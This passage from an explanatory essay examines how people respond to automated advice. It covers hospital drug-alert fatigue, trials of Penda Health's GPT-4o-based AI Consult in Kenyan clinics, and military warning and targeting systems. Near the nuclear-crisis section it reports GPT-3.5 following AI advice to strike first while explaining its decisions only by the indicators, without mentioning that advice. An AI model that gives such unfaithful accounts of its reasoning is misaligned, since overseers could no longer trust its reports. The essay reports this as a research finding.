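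Alert fatigue is the opposite of the failure in the Philadelphia trial, where the nearly hard stop took an option away from clinicians who had good reason to choose it. Clinicians with alert fatigue keep every option but choose as if the warning had never appeared. The warning still takes up their time, and the hospital may believe that the alerts protect against the danger.

The number of alerts makes the habit easy to understand. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites earlier research which found that patients in critical care generate about 100 alerts each per day. At one large academic health system, interruptive alerts appeared 53,106 times a month on the inpatient wards and took about 71 hours of clinicians' time. That averages less than five seconds per alert, enough to recognise a familiar warning but hardly enough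 to look up a blood test.

As the base-rate example suggests, a high override rate does not prove fatigue, and O'Sullivan and colleagues found that studies had no consistent measure of fatigue. Comparing overrides of serious and trivial alerts would be more informative. If clinicians dismissed both equally often and equally fast, the alerts would have stopped informing their decisions.

### Fewer alerts and quieter ones

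The obvious remedy is to remove the alerts that clinicians are right to ignore. Researchers in the Netherlands tried this in nine intensive care units, where patients often need drug combinations that would be unwise elsewhere. A panel of intensive-care doctors and pharmacists had judged only 62% of potential interaction alerts clinically relevant, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers then limited the alerts to high-risk combinations and, as Medical Xpress (2024) reports, published lists of which drug pairs need an alert and which do not.

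The units switched to the new alerts one after another in random order, so the researchers could compare units with and without them over the same months. Among 9,887 patients, the average number of high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug doses was 35.6 before the change and 26.2 after. After the researchers adjusted for differences between units and patients, the reduction was 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). Bell and colleagues also list a shorter stay in intensive care among the trial's benefits.

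This is good evidence for a short list of relevant alerts, but weaker evidence that removing alerts caused the improvement. Four of the nine units had no interaction alerts before the trial, so the overall result combines the effect of trimming alerts with the effect of introducing them.

A hospital can also keep an alert but stop it from interrupting. The University of Iowa did this with a warning that appeared when at least two of a patient's drugs had been on hold for more than 48 hours. The warning was not about drug interactions, but like interaction alerts, it repeatedly interrupted clinicians with pop-ups. *Transitioning Ineffective Medications on Hold Alert from Interruptive to Noninterruptive Alert* (2025) compares the six months before the change with the six months after. Clicks on the alert fell from 33,632 to 305. Drugs stayed on hold for a median of 81.5 hours before the change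 and 85.6 hours after, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22), and staff did not report more safety problems with held drugs.

More than 33,000 clicks therefore had little or no detectable effect. Clinicians almost never used the quieter alert, and an alert with no effect would have given the same figures, so the result does not show that the quieter alert works. Removing it entirely might have worked just as well. Passive alerts in general remain poorly tested. All four studies of them in Bell and colleagues' review reported better prescribing, but none was a randomised trial.

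Software that selects alerts more precisely could in principle reduce their number without missing dangers. Sheba Medical Center in Israel uses MedAware, a commercial system that applies machine learning to prescriptions. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that MedAware produced almost 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rule-based system, and that its alerts led to more than eight times as many changes in prescribing. The second figure could be a total or a rate per alert. If it is a rate, the total number of changes fell by about 90%, and some of the lost changes may have been useful. In a study at two Boston medical centres, the existing software would not have produced 68.2% of MedAware's alerts, so a hospital with too many alerts can still lack useful ones.

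Another approach is to change who receives the alert. Matching alerts to clinical roles, for example by sending some to pharmacists, was the only design compared by Hussain and colleagues that appeared to make prescribers accept more advice. A pharmacist can discard the irrelevant alerts and discuss the others with the prescriber. But involving pharmacists may not be enough. They were calling clinicians in the control group of the Philadelphia trial, and most of those clinicians still re-entered the order, at least within the ten minutes that the researchers counted.

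To make alerts more useful, Wright and colleagues suggest interrupting clinicians only for severe interactions and showing minor ones passively or not at all. Under their proposal, a warning about warfarin would show the patient's latest clotting test result, and the software would withhold the warning if that result made it irrelevant. The alert window would also let clinicians order the recommended test with a single click, so that more of them keep their promises to monitor the patient.

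Hospitals find it difficult to remove alerts even when most clinicians ignore them. Hussain and colleagues mention safety concerns and pressure from patient-safety groups. If a patient is injured after a hospital switches off a warning, people can trace the injury to that decision, whereas keeping the warning takes a few seconds at a time from each of thousands of clinicians. Some alerts serve purposes other than safety. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes a survey at one hospital in which the two alerts doctors disliked most concerned a pharmacy deadline and a cut in the hospital's payment for prescriptions of seven or more drugs. After the survey, the hospital removed two types of alert, including the one about seven or more drugs, but kept the deadline alert.

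## AI Consult in Kenyan clinics: a language model that checks the clinician

Penda Health, a company with 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to look for clinicians' mistakes while the patient is still there. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, a clinician with a three-year diploma who diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor. The model can read the whole record of a visit, including the clinician's own notes. Drug-interaction software only compares each order with a fixed list, so it cannot detect that a diagnosis fails to explain a blood test.

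*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a critiquing system called AI Consult. It runs whenever the clinician finishes typing in a key part of the record and moves on: the patient's complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines. The software sends everything written so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with instructions that summarise the relevant treatment guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider.

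Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a serious concern and opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then continue without changing anything, so a red alert interrupts the visit but is not a hard stop.

Penda experimented with the timing. It first considered running the model only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it uncomfortable to take back. Penda also chose red alerts for missing vital signs, but became more lenient about incomplete histories after these set off so many alerts in testing that clinicians risked alert fatigue.

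In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, describes a case in which the tool worked well. A four-month-old boy had a fever and a stuffy nose, and Njeri thought he had a cold. She then got a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. In this case, the alert widened the range of problems she considered.

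### Why clinicians seldom asked for advice

In the first version, which Penda introduced in February 2024, clinicians had to press a button and choose a type of advice. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that clinicians did so in 21.7% of about 258,000 visits over eight months, although the share rose from 4% to 47%. Slow internet connections were one obstacle. Clinicians also heard the patient's story before deciding whether to ask for advice, and often did not ask if the case seemed familiar. This is a poor way to choose which cases to check, because clinicians may feel just as sure when they have misread a case.

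In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the button to ask for advice. In 62% of these visits, the advice led to no change in the record. The reviewers judged that the model had given harmful advice in 115 visits, and that clinicians had adopted it fully or partly in 67 of them (58%). The researchers calculated that clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice.

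The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't necessarily mean that bad advice was more persuasive than good advice. The researchers audited the most serious cases and found that most involved omissions, such as AI Consult endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who then changed nothing could be counted as having adopted harmful advice, while beneficial advice counted as adopted only if the clinician changed something. The gap may therefore partly reflect a habit of leaving the notes unchanged.

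### The 2025 rollout

Penda built the automatic version so that clinicians would not have to ask for advice. In January 2025, it gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics and compared their visits with those of the other clinicians, nearly 40,000 visits in all. The model also ran for the clinicians without the tool but kept its alerts hidden, so Penda knew which alerts they would have received.

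To count errors, 108 physicians (29 from Kenya) rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, with 1 or 2 counting as an error. In the main period, from March to mid-April, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

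These are relative reductions. Korom and colleagues also report that the tool prevented one treatment error for about every 14 visits, which implies that treatment errors fell from roughly 57% of visits to 49%. The equivalent figures for diagnosis are about 35% and 29%. These high rates depend on what the raters counted as an error, and the raters often disagreed. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether the treatment contained an error scored 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters did not know which clinicians had the tool, so their disagreements more likely hid part of its effect than created a false one.

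The tool made little difference at first. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with at least one red alert unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. At the start, this rate was 35% to 40% whether or not clinicians saw the alerts. In that first month, the reduction in treatment errors was 4%, too small to distinguish from no effect.

Penda then made the software faster and worked harder to persuade clinicians to use it. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool, coaches contacted clinicians individually, and managers showed each clinician their left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. Clinicians with the tool also began to avoid mistakes before the tool flagged them. The share of their visits in which the model's first response in any category was red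 fell from 45% to 35%.

Clinicians were still as free to disagree with the tool as before, but the ranking gave them more reason not to. Rejecting a red alert for a good reason raised a clinician's rate just as much as not reading it. One clinician complained that the tool marked injections red even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting up all other medicines. The rate therefore probably improved partly because care got better and partly because clinicians felt some reluctance to be seen disagreeing. The physicians' ratings are better evidence that care improved, because Penda did not rank clinicians on them.

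Penda and OpenAI ran the study, and most of its authors worked for one or the other. OpenAI paid for it, selected the physicians who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Both organisations stood to benefit from a good result, which made an independent trial with patients' health as its main outcome more valuable.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that trial. The Gates Foundation funded it and the health organisation PATH sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

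The researchers randomly assigned 52 of 103 clinical officers to receive the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients from both groups between April and July 2025. They assigned clinicians instead of patients because a clinician who learned something from the tool with one patient would carry it over to the next. They counted treatment as failed if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death.

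Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). On these raw counts, the odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, they were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The two figures can show opposite effects if clinicians with the tool saw a larger share of their patients at clinics where treatment fails more often. In the invented example below, the tool reduces failures at both clinics, but the combined figures make it look harmful.

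| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, where failure is common | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, where failure is rare | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The real trial had the uneven split that makes it possible. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at the Pipeline clinic 90 saw a clinician with the tool and 585 saw one without it. This imbalance probably explains the reversal, although Agweyu and colleagues do not discuss it. A few clinicians with unusually many failures could also have contributed, since the adjustment also allows for differences between individual clinicians.

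The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it does not establish a benefit, because its confidence interval includes the possibility of no effect. The researchers estimate 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The "23% decrease in treatment failures" reported by Michigan Public is a decrease in the adjusted odds of failure, not in the number of patients whose treatment failed. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than the count suggests, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

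The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures but not a modest improvement. Bilal Mateen, one of the investigators, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Another investigator, Alastair Denniston, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary-care illnesses clear up with little treatment, so even much better decisions may barely change outcomes. The trial also began in the same clinics four days after the rollout study ended. Some clinicians in the control group may already have used the tool and learned from it, which would have made the groups more alike.

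Clinicians' records improved with the tool. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they rated the diagnosis and the treatment plan as appropriate were about 1.7 times as high when the clinician had the tool. However, they judged the care from the clinicians' notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write more, so the ratings may overstate the improvement in care. By the end of the 2025 rollout, the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Antibiotic decisions for patients with a fever showed no improvement. Clinicians made the correct decision for 42% of these patients with the tool and 46% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

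### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 91.8% safe and appropriate, 4.0% neutral, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The trial's flow diagram shows how clinicians responded to each kind.

| Experts' rating of the alert | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) | 918 |
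| Neutral | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) | 40 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) | 42 |
| All alerts | 195 (19.5%) | 573 (57.3%) | 232 (23.2%) | 1,000 |

Clinicians rejected 40% of the unsafe alerts and 22% of the safe ones, so they could partly tell good advice from bad. But they fully followed about a fifth of each kind, and at least partly followed 25 of the 42 unsafe alerts. Of the 11 alerts with the worst rating, they followed three fully and two partly. These numbers are small, and the investigators did not attribute any death or hospital admission in the trial to the tool.

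Unsafe alerts were so rare that the clinicians still rejected more good advice than bad. Their 232 refusals included 206 safe recommendations and 17 unsafe ones. Rejecting those alerts would have been better than following them only if acting on an unsafe alert did at least 12 times as much harm as ignoring a safe one. Drug-interaction alerts have the opposite problem, because so many are irrelevant that clinicians are often right to override them.

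The panel judged 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about the red alerts unjustified. This figure combines very different decisions, so it is limited evidence that clinicians used their freedom badly. The panel approved of 180 of the 195 decisions to follow an alert fully (92%), 86 of the 573 to follow it partly (15%) and 18 of the 232 to reject it (8%). In about two-thirds of the unjustified decisions, the clinician had taken some of the advice.

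Partial compliance is hard to judge because a single alert can recommend several actions. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a case from the earlier rollout in which a clinician had diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. The alert advised reconsidering the diagnosis, looking for a cause such as iron deficiency or chronic disease, considering more tests, and adding the anaemia to the treatment plan. The clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses, but the final record lists no new test. OpenAI presents this as a success, and the clinician did correct an important omission. A strict reviewer could object that the clinician adopted the first cause listed in the alert without confirming it.

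Clinicians may also have had reasons that were not in the record. Users of the earlier version told Obong'o and colleagues that it sometimes recommended drugs unavailable in Kenya or tests that clinics like theirs rarely perform.

The refusals are stronger evidence of poor judgement. The panel considered 18 refusals justified. Even if all 18 concerned safe alerts, the panel thought clinicians were wrong to reject at least 188 of the 206 safe alerts they turned down. Clinicians often didn't change what they did even when they had to look at a correct warning.

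### Whether a green tick discourages further search

Penda's first design for the automatic version showed nothing when the model had no concerns. Clinicians waited in case an alert was coming, so Penda added the green tick to show they could go on. Njeri describes such feedback as being told "you're on the right track". A tick is more explicit than silence and may encourage more reliance. A clinician who would otherwise have asked another question might stop when the tick appears.

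Visits that the model rated green still contained errors. In the 2025 study, the physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits in which the model's last response on treatment was green, compared with 54% for yellow and 68% for red. For diagnosis, the figures were 21%, 35% and 46%. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour. Of the seven safety reports about patients whose clinicians had the tool, three concerned problems for which it had not suggested a safer alternative. One of these involved a drug that was unsafe in early pregnancy.

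These error rates combine clinicians who saw the colours with clinicians who did not. They measure how informative a green response is, but not whether seeing one makes clinicians search less.

One result of the 2026 trial might suggest that the tool narrows clinicians' decisions. Clinicians with the tool classed 1,447 of 2,904 patients (50%) as at risk of type 2 diabetes, compared with 1,578 of 2,896 (54%) without it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.023). A green tick might have reassured clinicians enough that they stopped looking for a risk unrelated to the patient's complaint. New diagnoses of high blood pressure were also slightly less common with the tool (4.7% compared with 5.5%), though that difference could be due to chance.

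The diabetes result is too weak to support this reading. It was one of nine comparisons of prescribing and common conditions, and the researchers did not adjust for the number of comparisons. Even if the tool had no effect on any of them, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about one in five, assuming the comparisons were independent. The trial report also omits what colour the clinicians saw when they assessed these patients. Among those classed as at risk, clinicians tested similar proportions with the tool (5.1%) and without it (5.8%).

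Agweyu and colleagues suggest a harmless explanation, that the model identified patients who already had diabetes, so clinicians no longer classed them as only at risk. The published counts do not confirm this. Clinicians diagnosed diabetes in 32 patients when they had the tool and 33 when they did not, while the at-risk groups differed by 131 patients. The diabetes counts may leave out patients whose diabetes was already known, in which case they would not show whether the explanation is right.

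The broader results make a large harmful effect of green ticks unlikely. In the 2025 study, none of the specific kinds of error physicians recorded was more common with the tool. But in an average across all visits, a larger gain in red visits can offset a loss in green ones, as in the student flight task.

Penda already has data for a better test. During the 2025 rollout, the model ran unseen for half of the clinicians. Researchers could select the visits in which its first response on the diagnosis was green, and compare how often clinicians in each group, those who saw the green tick and those who didn't, then found something the model had missed.

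## Military warnings and target recommendations

A clinician who doubts AI Consult can examine the patient again, but a military crew that doubts a warning may have only a minute or two to decide and no way to see what triggered it. Acting wrongly or failing to act can kill people. In three well-known incidents, people had to decide whether to act on a warning, with very different results.

### Petrov, the Vincennes and a Patriot battery

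Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow. The centre's computer reported that satellites had detected an American missile launch, then four more. Petrov controlled no weapons, but his job was to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the satellites' sensors.

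On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards the ship. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down. The aircraft was an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and all 290 people aboard died.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both of its crew. The Patriot, which defends against aircraft and missiles, had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. In early April, another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

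The details of Petrov's decision come mainly from interviews he gave years later, and those of the other two cases mainly from official inquiries.

| | Petrov, 1983 | USS Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot and Tornado, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the display showed | Five missile launches | The aircraft's altitude as a number, and its transponder codes | An anti-radiation missile heading for the battery |
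| Time available | A few minutes | Less than four minutes from the captain's first warning to the decision to fire | About one minute |
| Other evidence | No confirmation from ground radar; far fewer missiles than he expected in an attack | A scheduled flight on a civilian route; no reply to radio warnings | No reply to an electronic friend-or-foe query; poor links with other units |
| What the procedures presumed | The duty officer would report an attack that the computer had detected | The captain would fire before a hostile aircraft could attack | The crew would fire in self-defence at anything that met the criteria for a missile |

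Petrov had good reasons to doubt his computer. He had learned that an American first strike would be massive, so a report of five missiles looked more like a malfunction than an attack. He also knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable. Ground radar could not yet have detected missiles below the horizon, so the lack of confirmation was weak evidence at first. He later admitted that he had not been certain. Expectations helped Petrov, but they may have misled the pilots who received the false engine-fire message.

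Petrov's case alone cannot show that people are good at such judgements. He is famous because he was right, but an officer who dismissed a real attack for the same reasons would have deprived his country of several minutes of warning.

The Patriot crew had less information. They sent the Tornado an electronic query, but it did not answer, probably because its identification equipment had failed, so their one check seemed to confirm the classification. Enemy missiles were rare, which was a better reason for doubt. According to a 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the war, while Iraq made nine attacks with ballistic missiles. If a system mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would give about four false warnings for every nine true ones. The board also found that Patriots operated largely automatically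 and that their crews had learned to trust the software.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) see the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, they write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected this output. The US Navy's inquiry supports only the narrower claim that Aegis recorded an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Aegis did not announce that the aircraft was an airliner, and the crew had to compare successive altitude readings to tell whether it was climbing.

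Crew members told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and transmitting a military code. The code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The inquiry suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort the other data unconsciously. If so, they did not notice that the display contradicted them, and so did not knowingly reject good advice. Aegis left the interpretation to the crew, who still settled on one explanation too early.

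### Advice and autonomous weapons

In the Tornado's case, a crew accepted a wrong classification and fired. In the F/A-18 incident, however, according to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, a commander ordered a Patriot battery to bring its launchers to readiness, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) use the Patriot air defence system to explain why advice and autonomy can be hard to tell apart. They define an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without human intervention. A decision support system describes a situation, predicts what will happen or recommends an action, and a person decides what to do. In manual mode,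 a Patriot operator decides whether to engage a target, but in automatic mode the system does so itself. Switching from manual to automatic is roughly a move from level 5 to level 6 or higher on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant can kill that person directly, whereas a support system that makes the same mistake does harm only if someone accepts its output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun therefore recommend different safeguards. For autonomous weapons, these include limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of an operation, and a means of stopping the weapon. For support systems, the main concern is whether users can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output.

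Support systems can also influence more of the decisions that lead to an attack than autonomous weapons can. Those weapons operate only when forces carry out a mission, whereas support systems can help find and rank targets, choose weapons, track people and assess the damage afterwards. A commander may therefore fully control the weapon but have little idea why the system ranked a particular target first.

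States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for years, but have no comparable forum for support systems. Blanchard and Bruun describe three possible responses: adding support systems to the existing talks, starting a separate process, or doing neither. They recommend that states consider whether a separate process is needed, but don't choose one of the three themselves.

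### How West Point cadets responded to advice

Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 to test how future officers respond to advice. They had invited 529 cadets and offered a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or younger who had attended university, drawn from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

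Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an adversary, based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten test rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In the later, harder rounds, an important feature could be completely hidden.

In most rounds, participants gave an answer, then saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether its source was well tested or still in testing. They recorded a switch whenever the final answer differed from the first. In the remaining rounds, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

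The researchers measured automation bias in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's answer against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and the comparison group did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). The totals of 516 and 1,592 include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong AI advice, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes toward AI, and AI background.

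Cadets also responded more than the comparison group to how well the source had been tested. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when it was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the comparison group switched in 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the advice came from an AI or a person made little difference to either group. These rates are uncertain because overall switching is about twice as high in the paper's summary statistics (14% for cadets and 23% for the others) as in its text, though cadets switched less often in both.

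Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' results, but the cadets may also have done better because they were more skilled at the task. They answered 77% of the practice rounds correctly, compared with 52% in the other group, which is barely better than guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have good reason to follow advice from a well-tested source. The difference between the groups remained when the model adjusted for practice scores, so skill may not explain all of it. But a person's background in AI had no significant effect in the model, so there is little support for the idea that lessons about AI protected the cadets.

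The paper reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the comparison group in 45.1%, and calls this algorithm aversion. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is close to the 519 or so easier rounds in which they would have received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%). It therefore seems to include many rounds in which a cadet was already right and the AI agreed, so the cadet had nothing to change.

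The survey could test only commission errors, because participants had no opportunity to act when the system was silent. They risked nothing by being wrong, and they had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which may have made the advice easier to resist. Chatbots became common in the three years between the two surveys. Officers in combat may also have orders about how far to trust a system. Kahn and colleagues note that if those orders require more trust than the system's accuracy justifies, the organisation is at fault, not a biased operator.

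### Nuclear warnings and generative AI

An undergraduate thesis tested a situation closer to Petrov's. Its 113 participants worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 1 minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the probability of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

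In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but participants with an AI system saw an estimated 67% chance of attack and a recommendation to strike first. The experimenter had written the AI's outputs. Of the participants who had seen the AI perform well in all four earlier crises, 31.4% (11 of 35) launched a nuclear attack, compared with 8.8% (3 of 34) of those without AI advice and 9.1% (4 of 44) of those whose AI had made an obvious mistake in an earlier crisis. The effect is statistically significant, but with groups this small, its size is very uncertain.

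Four good assessments are some reason to trust a system. But the AI here supposedly used only the 25 indicators that participants could read for themselves, so its alarm was based on no evidence they lacked. That makes it harder to defend their decision to follow it as sensible.

Exposure to a failure seems to have worked better than the order to verify, which had no effect in the student flight task. But the experiment did not test whether people who had seen the AI fail would still believe it when its warning was true, so they may have learned when to doubt it or just trusted it less. The experiment also had no group with a human adviser, so some of the effect may come from expert advice in general. Most participants (68%) reported no relevant expertise.

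The same thesis tested two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on the crises in 60 runs. Without AI advice, neither launched an attack in the final crisis. With advice from the reliable system, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four of ten. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 explained its decision by describing the indicators as alarming, without mentioning the advice. Both models are now old, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models would behave. The result still suggests a problem with using one model to check another, because the second may repeat the first's conclusion while appearing to have reached it independently.

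Petrov's computer reported launches that ground radar could confirm or rule out within minutes. Generative AI can also describe what an adversary intends and how a crisis might develop, but radar cannot check predictions about another government's decisions. Some security scholars worry that such accounts will narrow the choices leaders consider. Planners who repeatedly read about nuclear escalation may start to treat it as a normal outcome. A system may also present an ambiguous move as clear evidence of hostility. If one government then prepares for an attack, its adversary may see the preparations as a threat and respond, so the prediction helps cause the crisis.

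Iran's retaliation against an American base in Qatar in 2025 illustrates the concern about ambiguous moves. Iran designed the strike to avoid casualties, and human analysts recognised this as restraint. An automated system might have classified the strike simply as aggression.

These concerns rest mainly on theory, invented scenarios and war games, and the games have had mixed results. Language models playing leaders have tended to escalate, but in a 2024 game about a crisis over Taiwan, human players delayed their decisions to examine the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations. Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argue that unemotional analysis could help leaders understand an adversary's position and find ways to back down. Much may depend on what leaders ask for. If they required a system to offer a peaceful explanation beside each hostile one, they could end up considering more options.

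### Targeting tools as choice architecture

Choice architecture is how options are presented to the person choosing, including which ones appear, in what order, and what happens by default. Critics apply the term to software that recommends targets or courses of action to military commanders.

American doctrine describes targeting as a cycle of six steps. Staff establish the commander's objectives, develop and prioritise targets, analyse the available weapons, assign forces, carry out the mission and assess the results. Software that nominates and ranks targets is used early in the cycle. By the time a commander has to approve an attack, the question is usually which target to strike and how. The commander can still wait, ask for more intelligence or strike nothing, but a ranked list of targets does not include those choices. The commander may also be unable to see what the software left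 out, as with the short list at level 3 of the automation scale.

The critics' legal argument concerns proportionality. International humanitarian law prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. It also requires attackers to take precautions to avoid or reduce that harm. No formula determines what is excessive, so a commander has to judge each case. The critics fear that scores and casualty estimates make this judgement look like a calculation the software has already done, and that commanders will then neglect precautions.

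Numbers can have this effect without AI. The United States used to limit how many civilian deaths a commander could accept in a strike without higher approval. The limits were meant to trigger a review, not to define what was lawful, but a commander could anchor on the limit and come to see any number below it as acceptable. The Pentagon had dropped these limits from its doctrine by 2018.

Defenders of targeting software reply that people still make the important decisions, because commanders choose the objectives, the confidence required before the system nominates a target, and the rules for approving a strike. This is a fair objection to the claim that the software decides whom to kill. But it also means that, as with collision warnings, people make much of the decision before anyone looks at a particular target. A general rule works well for aircraft on a collision course because the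 problem changes little from one encounter to the next, but it is less reliable for deciding whether a building that was once a barracks still is one.

Another reply is that software may make attacks more accurate. Blanchard and Bruun mention proposals to use AI to map critical infrastructure and improve estimates of civilian harm. A system could also offer commanders more courses of action than their staff would have thought of. And people can misread a situation badly without a software recommendation, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

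Better accuracy for each strike need not mean fewer mistakes in total, however, if the software also makes strikes faster:

wrong strikes = number of strikes × share of strikes that are wrong

If software halves the share of strikes that are wrong but allows four times as many strikes, the number of wrong strikes doubles. Before 2026, according to Kahn and colleagues, an American army corps using the Maven Smart System needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 Iraq war. This is much more efficient, but it leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

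Evidence from real operations is scarce. In *Maven's dawn*, a report for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, Shabibi (2026) analysed early American use of AI in Somalia. Civilian harm rose after the military introduced AI, and the analysis found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. This counts against confident claims of greater accuracy, but does not establish that AI caused the increase, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, which could have increased civilian harm.

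### The disputed reports about Lavender

The dispute over Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, is partly about whether the human reviewers or the rules were at fault. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it despite knowing that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male.

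Israel's military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

Citing a later Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues think operators probably had longer to decide on a strike than the few seconds described in the early reports. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept under their rules of engagement.

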